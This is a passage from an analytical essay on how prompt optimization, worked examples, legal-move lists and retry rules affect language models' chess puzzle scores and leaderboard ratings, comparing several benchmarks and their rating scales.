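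SIMBA could not be used with Jev 1.13 because it needs a model whose temperature it can vary, and Jev 1.13 is a classifier that picks a move from the legal list without writing any text. The table gives the share of 559 test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimized prompt | Optimizer | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | 5.90% | SIMBA | no |
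| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 9.30% | GEPA | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 10.44% | GEPA | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | 12.28% | GEPA | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 16.28% | GEPA | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 33.87% | SIMBA | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | no improvement | none | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | 32.74% | SIMBA | no |

Four models improved significantly. Flash Lite solved about 42 more puzzles, which moved it past Luna and Muse, while the other three solved 10 or 11 more. A ranking of these models therefore depends partly on whether someone has optimized the prompts.

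Luna gained nothing. BootstrapRandomSearch and SIMBA returned the original prompt in all three runs, and BootstrapFewShot cut its score to 23.20%.

Using a better model helped more than improving the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the meta-model, solved 55.40% of the puzzles with the starting instruction, but each request cost about 54 times as much as a request to Flash Lite.

Lesort and colleagues compared 43 combinations of model and optimizer with the starting prompt and didn't adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons. They found 14 significant gains, and chance alone would produce about two, so most are probably real. But the tests account only for how much the score varied between runs on the same puzzles, so a gain of 10 puzzles might be repeatable on this set and still disappear on a new one. The table also shows the best of up to six optimizers, selected by test score,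 which slightly inflates the result.

Each optimizer ran with its recommended settings rather than an equal budget, so the study can't show which search method is best for a given amount of computing. Most of the models also ran with little or no reasoning, and none could write more than 16,384 tokens per reply. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark with one fixed prompt and no list of legal moves, now allows a million output tokens per puzzle. Optimized prompts might matter less when a model can reason at that length.

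### Examples or advice

Flash Lite's results show fairly clearly that adding examples helped more than changing the instruction. The four optimizers that usually add examples brought it to between 32.4% and 33.9%. COPRO, which changes only the instruction, brought it to 29.1%, with large differences between runs, and GEPA, which wrote longer instructions, brought it to 27.0%.

The winning SIMBA prompts for Flash Lite averaged only 930 characters. Examples made up about 78% of that text, and chess guidance made up the rest. In the run that Lesort and colleagues print in full, SIMBA added three solved positions after the original sentence but no advice. The answer gives checkmate in two of the positions and check in the third.

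One of the three answers is in SAN, as Re3+, while the other two are in UCI. The move is checkmate, so it should be written Re3#. This inconsistency can't have done much harm, because the spread of the three SIMBA scores implies that every run exceeded 32%.

Better formatting can explain only a small part of Flash Lite's gain. With the starting prompt, 4.9% of its replies were illegal or unreadable. If these errors were spread evenly, about two dozen fell in the one- and two-move puzzles. That is well short of the 42 extra puzzles it solved, and each corrected reply would still have had to be the right move. The examples more likely changed which legal moves the model chose, perhaps by making it more likely to play checks and other forcing moves. Flash Lite wrote only about 14 tokens per reply, so it had little room to work out a tactic in writing.

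GEPA's winning prompts were longer, at 2,109 to 3,626 characters on average, and combined chess advice with formatting rules and a role for the model. They produced the best scores for Jev, Qwen, Haiku and DeepSeek, but no gain was much above two points.

A much smaller trial also suggests that long advice has limited value. In *Trying out the GEPA prompt optimizer with chess puzzles*, kosti used GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini with five training puzzles and five validation puzzles. After 40 minutes, GEPA had produced several pages of rules, including how to decode each field of a FEN and how to verify that a move gives check. The score hardly changed, which kosti blamed partly on the feedback given to the optimizer and partly on the model's difficulty in reading positions, a problem that a prompt may not be able to fix. Five puzzles are too few to detect a moderate gain, but the result makes sense,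 since telling a model to read the board correctly doesn't make it able to.

Most of the improvement in Lesort and colleagues' study was on puzzles rated below 2200, especially short ones and those with checkmate in two. On longer puzzles, models often found more of the individual moves without completing many more solutions. Flash Lite's median regret on puzzles of three to five moves fell from 1,059 to 568 centipawns, but the puzzle score mostly doesn't reflect this because it only credits complete solutions.

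### Other models and real games

If a winning prompt contains generally useful chess advice, it should help other models too. Lesort and colleagues tested the highest-scoring prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on the other seven models. Luna had no improved prompt, so it served only as a target. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two.

Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It may have worked on them because Jev writes no text, so a prompt can't help Jev by improving the format of its answers. This is a guess, because the transfer test didn't test the parts of the prompt separately.

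With Jev's prompt, DeepSeek solved 17.59% of the puzzles, more than with any prompt the optimizers found for DeepSeek itself. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't prove that no better prompt exists. Even Luna's average rose slightly with Jev's prompt, though not significantly. The researchers labeled Haiku's gains from borrowed prompts significant, but its replies were identical in every run, so they gave that label to any increase.

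Solving puzzles is also a narrow skill. In a puzzle there is a winning move to find, but in most positions of a real game there isn't. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against full-strength Stockfish from ten opening positions, with at most ten moves by the model and 30 games per prompt. None showed a significant drop in mean regret:

| Model | Mean regret, before and after | Median regret, before and after | Lost by checkmate, before and after |
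|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite | 56 → 53 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

This is decent evidence that the puzzle gain didn't carry over for Flash Lite, since its mean regret was low and varied little between runs. Its illegal or unreadable replies also rose from 5 in 278 attempts to 10 in 267, though this could be chance.

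The other two results are harder to interpret. A few moves that allowed checkmate dominated the mean regret, which could hide an improvement in ordinary moves. Median regret fell and fewer games ended in a loss by checkmate, but 30 games are too few to establish a gain, and the two prompts led to different positions.

The content of Flash Lite's prompt could explain the lack of transfer. Its three examples of winning attacks are useful when the test consists of such attacks, but they offer little guidance on where to put a bishop in a quiet opening and could encourage a model to give pointless checks.

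Every prompt in these experiments used FEN, which had worked well in preliminary tests, so the searches explored different instructions and examples but not different notations.

### When worked examples help

The evidence on whether examples help looks contradictory. Adding sample outputs to the prompt made GPT-3.5 play illegal moves more often in Chapman's test, but three worked examples greatly helped GPT-4o in Dynomight's. In Lesort and colleagues' study, the effect ranged from a large gain to a large loss. The next table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the two optimizers that add only examples. The reply lengths are for the starting prompt.

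| Model | Tokens per reply | BootstrapFewShot | BootstrapRandomSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | no text | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | +6.1 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | −8.5 | prompt unchanged |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | −3.0 | −1.3 |

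One possible explanation is that "example" means two different things. Chapman's samples showed only a format, whereas Dynomight's examples and those in the DSPy studies were solved cases. But Luna's score fell with solved cases too, so this distinction can't be the full explanation.

Worked examples may also do little to help a capable model. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that, for strong models, they mainly align the answer's format and seldom improve reasoning. Lesort and colleagues' prompts already described the required format in detail, so examples had less to add.

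Whether the model reasons before it answers seems to matter more. The two models that wrote long replies, Luna and Muse, both did worse with examples, though Muse's decline could be due to chance. Examples have also hurt reasoning models outside chess. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models worked solutions to related math and science problems. Every model's accuracy fell, and it fell further with more examples. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), examples also significantly harmed models specialized in reasoning. The paper attributes the harm to distraction, because the model has to adapt to the examples' style and format while it solves the problem, and it no longer needs their guidance.

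Examples might also cut the reasoning short. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without chat training, notes that demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems. If Luna saw several positions followed immediately by a move, it may have answered too soon. Muse became cheaper to run with its best optimized prompt, which Lesort and colleagues suspect was due to more efficient reasoning. They don't report how long Luna's replies were with the harmful examples, so this explanation remains untested for Luna's loss, the largest in the study.

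Examples don't always help models that give short replies, however. Among the five models that wrote about a dozen tokens, only Flash Lite gained much. It was also by far the best of the five at the start, so perhaps it had unused skill that examples could bring out and the others did not. With only one such model, it is hard to tell whether this or some other peculiarity of Flash Lite explains the gain.

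Differences between models don't fully explain when MIPROv2 helps, because its effect on GPT-4o Mini varied between experiments. The model improved in the raw.sh experiment, but its score fell from 5.84% to 4.95% in Lesort and colleagues' study. It was given a move list and wrote out its reasoning in the raw.sh experiment, whereas in the other study it was given a FEN and answered with only a move. The puzzles, scoring and example sets also differed, but the contrast suggests that the same kind of example can help with one prompt format and not with another.

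Adding more examples doesn't solve the problem either. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro complete games in which full-strength Stockfish beat its weakest setting, then had them play against that weakest setting. Adding games had little effect on the results and didn't reduce illegal moves, even when the prompt included the legal moves. GPT-4o did best, particularly with PGN, but still lost most of its games.

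When the test game was identical to the game in the prompt, all the models except o1-mini copied the moves well. But a new game requires moves that no example contains, and the models' own earlier moves already showed them the format. Unlike Dynomight's prompt for GPT-4o, these prompts also didn't ask the model to repeat the game before moving, so Dynomight's large gain may have depended on combining examples with replay.

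Because the results vary so much, experimenters should test each model both with and without examples. BootstrapRandomSearch makes this kind of comparison during training, and it kept Luna's original prompt. BootstrapFewShot added examples without making the comparison, and Luna's score fell by more than a quarter.

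## How far published ratings depend on the test set-up

Most public leaderboards run every model through a single harness and publish one rating for each. Comparing a model's ratings across several leaderboards gives some idea of how much the set-up matters, but leaderboards also differ in their opponents, rating scales and how long they let a model reason.

### What the leaderboards ask and how they set their scales

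Kolasani and colleagues created the LLM Chess benchmark. Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning competitions, hosts a text chess contest on Game Arena, and *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025) describes the contest's rules. A smaller independent leaderboard reports results as Lichess ratings and covers the most recent models.

| | LLM Chess | Kaggle text chess | Lichess-scale leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
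| Position | Unicode diagram, on request | FEN | FEN and a letter diagram |
| Earlier moves | none | PGN | move list |
| Legal moves | on request | none | none |
| After an illegal reply | loss at the third failure in one turn | up to three more tries, then a loss | one retry, loss at the second illegal move |
| Opponents that set the scale | levels of the Dragon engine | Stockfish levels 0 to 3 | human-like engines, a stronger engine and a random mover |

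Kolasani's group uses Komodo's Dragon engine because its levels have estimated ratings on the site Chess.com. Level 1 is rated about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. The researchers find the rating that best fits a model's results and add 35 points because the models always play Black. This method gave o3 at low reasoning effort a rating of 758 in 2025, plus or minus about 65 points, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player. Kolasani and colleagues have since changed the calculation on their leaderboard, and by June 2026 it also included games against the random opponent.

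Kaggle uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one strength number per model to the results of all the pairings, then converts it into an estimated human rating through games against weak versions of Stockfish. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4 in August 2025. *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* gives nearly the same rating for Grok 4 but 2500 for o3, which is probably an error, since the same article places the models far below expert humans. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives the latest official standings, from February 2026, with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top, but its text includes no ratings.

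The Lichess-scale leaderboard had these ratings for new models in late 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 1783 | 1410–2156 | 4 |

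The intervals are too wide to rank most of these models. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still had the highest rating, 1643, of any model that doesn't reason before answering.

### ChessBench and the jump from 8% to 73%

ChessBench, another public benchmark, has very different ratings. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its results from July 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119, Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1100, GPT-5.4 at 1029 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 1015. The summary doesn't describe the prompt, the retry rule or the opponents used to set the rating scale.

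It is also a second-hand source. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the source during a long argument with him. He also quotes a later reply in which Claude listed mistakes he had corrected, including a wrong reference and a mismatched paper.

The summary's central claim is that the models play badly because they lose track of the board. ChessBench measures this with a coherence score, the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. The summary's figure of at most 8.5% forfeited games for the best model comes from GPT-5.4's coherence of 0.915. The top-rated model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, has a coherence of 0.810, so up to 19% of its games could contain an illegal move. Whether those games were forfeits depends on the retry rule. GPT-5.4 is also rated 120 points lower than Gemini despite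 its better coherence, so illegal moves can't be the only cause of the low ratings.

The summary's main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The summary omits the version of Opus, the prompt and the number of positions. An improvement is plausible, since *ChessArena* found that models made legal moves much more often with such lists, but both figures are surprisingly low. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, four versions of Claude Opus gave a legal move on the first try 90% to 95% of the time without reasoning or a list.

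The percentages may count games rather than moves. A model that makes legal moves 94% of the time would get through 40 moves without an error in about 8% of games, and one that does so 99.2% of the time would in about 73%. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the claim with the other leaderboard. It would also mean that the list reduced illegal moves from about 6% to under 1%, a large improvement but much smaller than the original claim suggests.

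### From illegal moves to rating points

The difference between moves and games matters because a forfeit turns one bad reply into a lost game. If a model gives an illegal reply with probability p and its errors are independent, it survives n moves with probability

S = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model completes a share S of its games, scores s in those games, and loses the rest by forfeit, its overall score is S × s. Suppose the model chooses moves exactly as well as its opponent, so that s is 50%, and every game lasts 40 moves. The table shows how different retry rules affect its results. The rating change applies when the first illegal reply loses the game.

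| Illegal replies | Games survived, no retry | Rating change | Games survived, one retry per move | Games survived, four tries per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 90% | −33 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 67% | −120 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 13% | −465 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 0.001% | below −2,000 | 8% | 86% |

Two models with error rates of 0.25% and 5% would therefore be rated about 430 points apart even if their legal moves were equally good. These are roughly the rates Chapman found for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as Black and for the best chat prompts. With four tries per move, the same two models would have almost identical ratings.

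Retries help less in practice than the table suggests, because a model that has lost track of a bishop's position may propose another illegal bishop move. *Game Arena* lets experimenters repeat the prompt unchanged, tell the model that its move was illegal, or also explain which rule the move broke. Two harnesses with the same number of retries can therefore give different amounts of help.

Game length matters too, because a model that can't beat a weak opponent quickly has more chances to forfeit. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against the random opponent, o3 at medium effort won after about 20 of its own moves on average, while GPT-4o's games lasted about 97. With a 1% chance of error on each move and no retries, a player would get through 20 moves without forfeiting 82% of the time, but 97 moves only 38% of the time.

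Forfeits also make the estimated rating depend on the choice of opponent. A model that forfeits 87% of its games can score at most 13%, even if it wins all the others. The Elo formula would then put it about 333 points below its opponent, giving it a rating of −83 against an opponent rated 250 and 917 against one rated 1250.

o3's results may show a mild version of this. A player with a true rating of 758 should score about 94% as Black against Dragon's level 1, but o3 scored 81.8%, which alone implies a rating of about 546. Its 71.9% against level 5 implies about 948. Timeouts could partly explain the difference. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes gave no answer within ten minutes, and Kolasani's group counted those games as losses against Dragon. A fixed share of such losses would lower the score most against weak opponents. But o3 played only 32 or 33 games at each level, and the gaps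 between Dragon's levels may not be the same for language models as for people.

About 62% of the models' mistakes in LLM Chess were replies in which the harness could not find a valid action, rather than illegal moves. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32.3% against the random opponent, largely for this reason. The researchers combined it with two copies of GPT-4.1 mini and had another GPT-4.1 model write the final reply. The combination completed every game and scored 62.9%, a gain of about 220 rating points. The other models may have contributed some chess ability, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each scored below 50% alone. Most of the gain probably came from ability that DeepSeek-R1 already had but that its badly formatted replies had hidden.

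A harness can also hide illegal replies by replacing them with random legal moves. If it did this immediately, a model with a 5% error rate would complete every game, but on average two of its 40 moves would be random. Its rating would still fall, and the drop would look like poor judgment. Dynomight's harness chose a random move only after ten failed tries. *Game Arena* has a smaller random element. If a model writes Nd2 when two knights can go there, the harness picks one of them at random.

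Tests on single positions largely avoid these effects. In a benchmark like Epoch AI's, a model that gives an illegal answer fails only that puzzle, so if 5% of its answers are illegal, they lower its score by at most five percentage points.

### The same model under two set-ups

Several models have ratings from more than one leaderboard. The brackets give 95% intervals where the data allow them:

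| Model | Lower rating | Higher rating | Gap | How firm is the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 758 (693–823), LLM Chess, low effort | 1334 (1079–1589), Lichess scale | 576 | scales differ by about this much |
| o3 | 758 (693–823), LLM Chess, low effort | 1686, Kaggle | 928 | scale, effort and opponents differ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 (223–468), Lichess scale | 1343, Kaggle | 998 | similar prompts, different retries and scales |
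| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1149, ChessBench | 2037 (1923–2152), Lichess scale, medium effort | 888 | ChessBench's set-up is unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 464 (348–580), Lichess scale, medium effort | 1119, ChessBench | 655 | ChessBench's set-up is unknown |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029, ChessBench | 1148 (956–1339), Lichess scale, high effort | 119 | could be chance |

None of these gaps measures the effect of the prompt alone, because even players that use no prompt get different ratings on different scales. A player that moves at random is rated −122 on LLM Chess, but the Lichess-scale leaderboard fixes it at 400, Lichess's minimum rating. That leaderboard also fixes Maia-1100, an engine trained to play like a human rated 1100, at 1628. The same engine is rated 1979 in Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, a results table that appears to come from *ChessArena*.

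o3 is rated 880 points above the random player on LLM Chess and 934 points above it on the Lichess scale. Measured from this common reference, the two ratings differ by 54 points, compared with 576 in the table, so it would be badly wrong to read the 576 points as the benefit of a better prompt. The prompts may still have made a difference, because the interval on the Lichess scale is about 250 points either way and two effects could have cancelled out.

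The test set-up probably did affect GPT-4o's ratings. On LLM Chess, the November 2024 version scored 47.9% against the random player over 71 games, so the two were about equally strong. On the Lichess scale, its rating after 211 games is −53, about 450 points below the random player. LLM Chess offers a list of legal moves and allows three failures per turn, while the Lichess-scale leaderboard offers no list and allows only one retry. On that leaderboard, GPT-4o's first reply was illegal 16.5% of the time. A random player never makes an illegal move, so it can finish above a model that forfeits most of its games. The legal-move list and the retry rule are the most likely causes of the difference, although the data don't show how much each contributed.

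Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings on Kaggle and the Lichess-scale leaderboard differ by almost 1,000 points. Both harnesses supply a FEN and the move history without a list of legal moves, so the retry rule is an obvious possible cause. The model's first reply was illegal 7.2% of the time on the Lichess-scale leaderboard. If errors are independent, Kaggle's four tries per move would let it complete nearly every 40-move game without forfeiting. With one retry, it would avoid forfeiting in 81% of games if the allowance resets each move, or in about 20% if a second illegal move anywhere in the game loses. Against equal opponents, these forfeits would lower its rating by between 65 and 390 points. The rest of the gap would have to come from the rating scales, the opponents or other details of the harnesses.

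ChessBench's ratings are the hardest to reconcile with the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 30 points there and by more than 1,500 on the Lichess scale. A different zero point can't explain this, because it would shift both models' ratings equally. Some difference between the tests must have affected the two models unequally, such as the prompt, the required notation, the reasoning effort or the handling of failed replies. GPT-5.5's coherence of 0.890 suggests that it rarely made illegal moves in ChessBench, and 2% to 3% of its first replies on the Lichess-scale leaderboard were illegal when it reasoned. The cause remains unknown without ChessBench's settings.

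Reasoning effort alone can produce a gap this large. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, where the prompt format stays the same, Gemini 3 Flash Preview is rated 328 (interval 176–480) at minimal effort and 1866 (interval 1662–2069) at medium effort. But more effort doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 is rated between 378 and 523 at all four of its reasoning levels, with no steady rise. A published rating that omits the effort setting therefore can't support a conclusion about prompt format.

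### Best known prompt or fixed plain prompt

Because the test set-up affects ratings so much, leaderboard designers have to decide whether to try to find the best prompt for each model or give every model the same one.

The best argument for searching for a better prompt is that a rating is supposed to measure chess ability, and a poor prompt can only give a lower limit on that ability. A rating for GPT-4o from before Dynomight improved its prompt would have been accurate for that prompt but misleading about the model. This matters most in the kind of capability evaluation that concerned Chapman, because determined users will try other prompts after the first plain one.

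Even when every model gets the same prompt, the board format will suit some models better than others. In the LLM Chess ablations, switching from the Unicode board to FEN helped o4-mini far more than Grok 3 Mini.

The search for the best prompt could also include the harness, the code around the model. *AutoHarness* (2026) treats an agent as a model combined with its harness and has the model write the harness code. In its simplest form, the code calls the model and rejects answers that don't meet a learned definition of what is acceptable. The paper argues that hand-designed harnesses are brittle and require new work for each game. If a model can write a working legality check, there is a reasonable case for counting that as part of its ability. But a model that can write code could also write a chess engine, and the rating would then measure programming more than chess. A best-prompt rating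 therefore needs a rule about what the harness may calculate.

Rating each model with its best prompt also requires a shared limit on how many prompts developers can try. If one developer tries 500 prompts and another tries five, the ranking partly reflects their effort. Picking the best result inflates the rating too. Badanin's margin of error is about 70 points after 100 games, so if 20 equally good prompts were each tested over 100 games, the best would look roughly 65 points better than average by luck. Playing new games with the winning prompt removes this bias but takes more compute.

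The case for a fixed prompt is partly practical, since it takes little work, other people can repeat the test, and developers can't gain an advantage by tuning the prompt for their own model. *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* presents using the same harness for every model as the basis for a fair contest. A fixed prompt also makes progress easier to follow, because a rise in rating from one model to the next can't come from a better prompt.

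Coping with an unfamiliar format is arguably part of chess ability. A person who knows chess can play from a diagram, a move list or a spoken description, so a model that needs one exact layout has a weakness, and most users will never discover that layout. Kolasani and colleagues take a similar view. They wanted to test whether models can both choose moves and follow instructions over a whole game. They left out the move history partly because engines such as Stockfish can find the best move from the position alone, and they wanted to hold language models to the same standard.

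However, they also offered the models legal moves, because many couldn't play consistently without them and scores would have bunched at the bottom. That was a sensible way to get useful data, but even a fixed prompt involves choices about how much to help. Their result for o3 is best read as its strength in that interactive test, not as the limit of its chess ability.

A leaderboard could publish both kinds of rating. A fixed prompt is better for comparing models as people ordinarily use them, provided the leaderboard shows the prompt, effort and retry rule next to the rating. For estimating what a model can do, a searched prompt is better, provided the leaderboard reports the number of attempts and takes the final rating from new games. If a model's two ratings were close, its fixed-prompt rating would be much better evidence of its ability.

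Chess Arena, an open server separate from the *ChessArena* platform, rates each combination of model, settings and harness separately, so it doesn't have to choose a single prompt. It supplies a diagram, a list of pieces and the legal moves, and the user's own program handles the rest. It also publishes one rating per model that pools results across harnesses. In September 2026 no model had played under more than one configuration or in more than six games, so its ratings could not yet be used to measure the effect of changing the harness.
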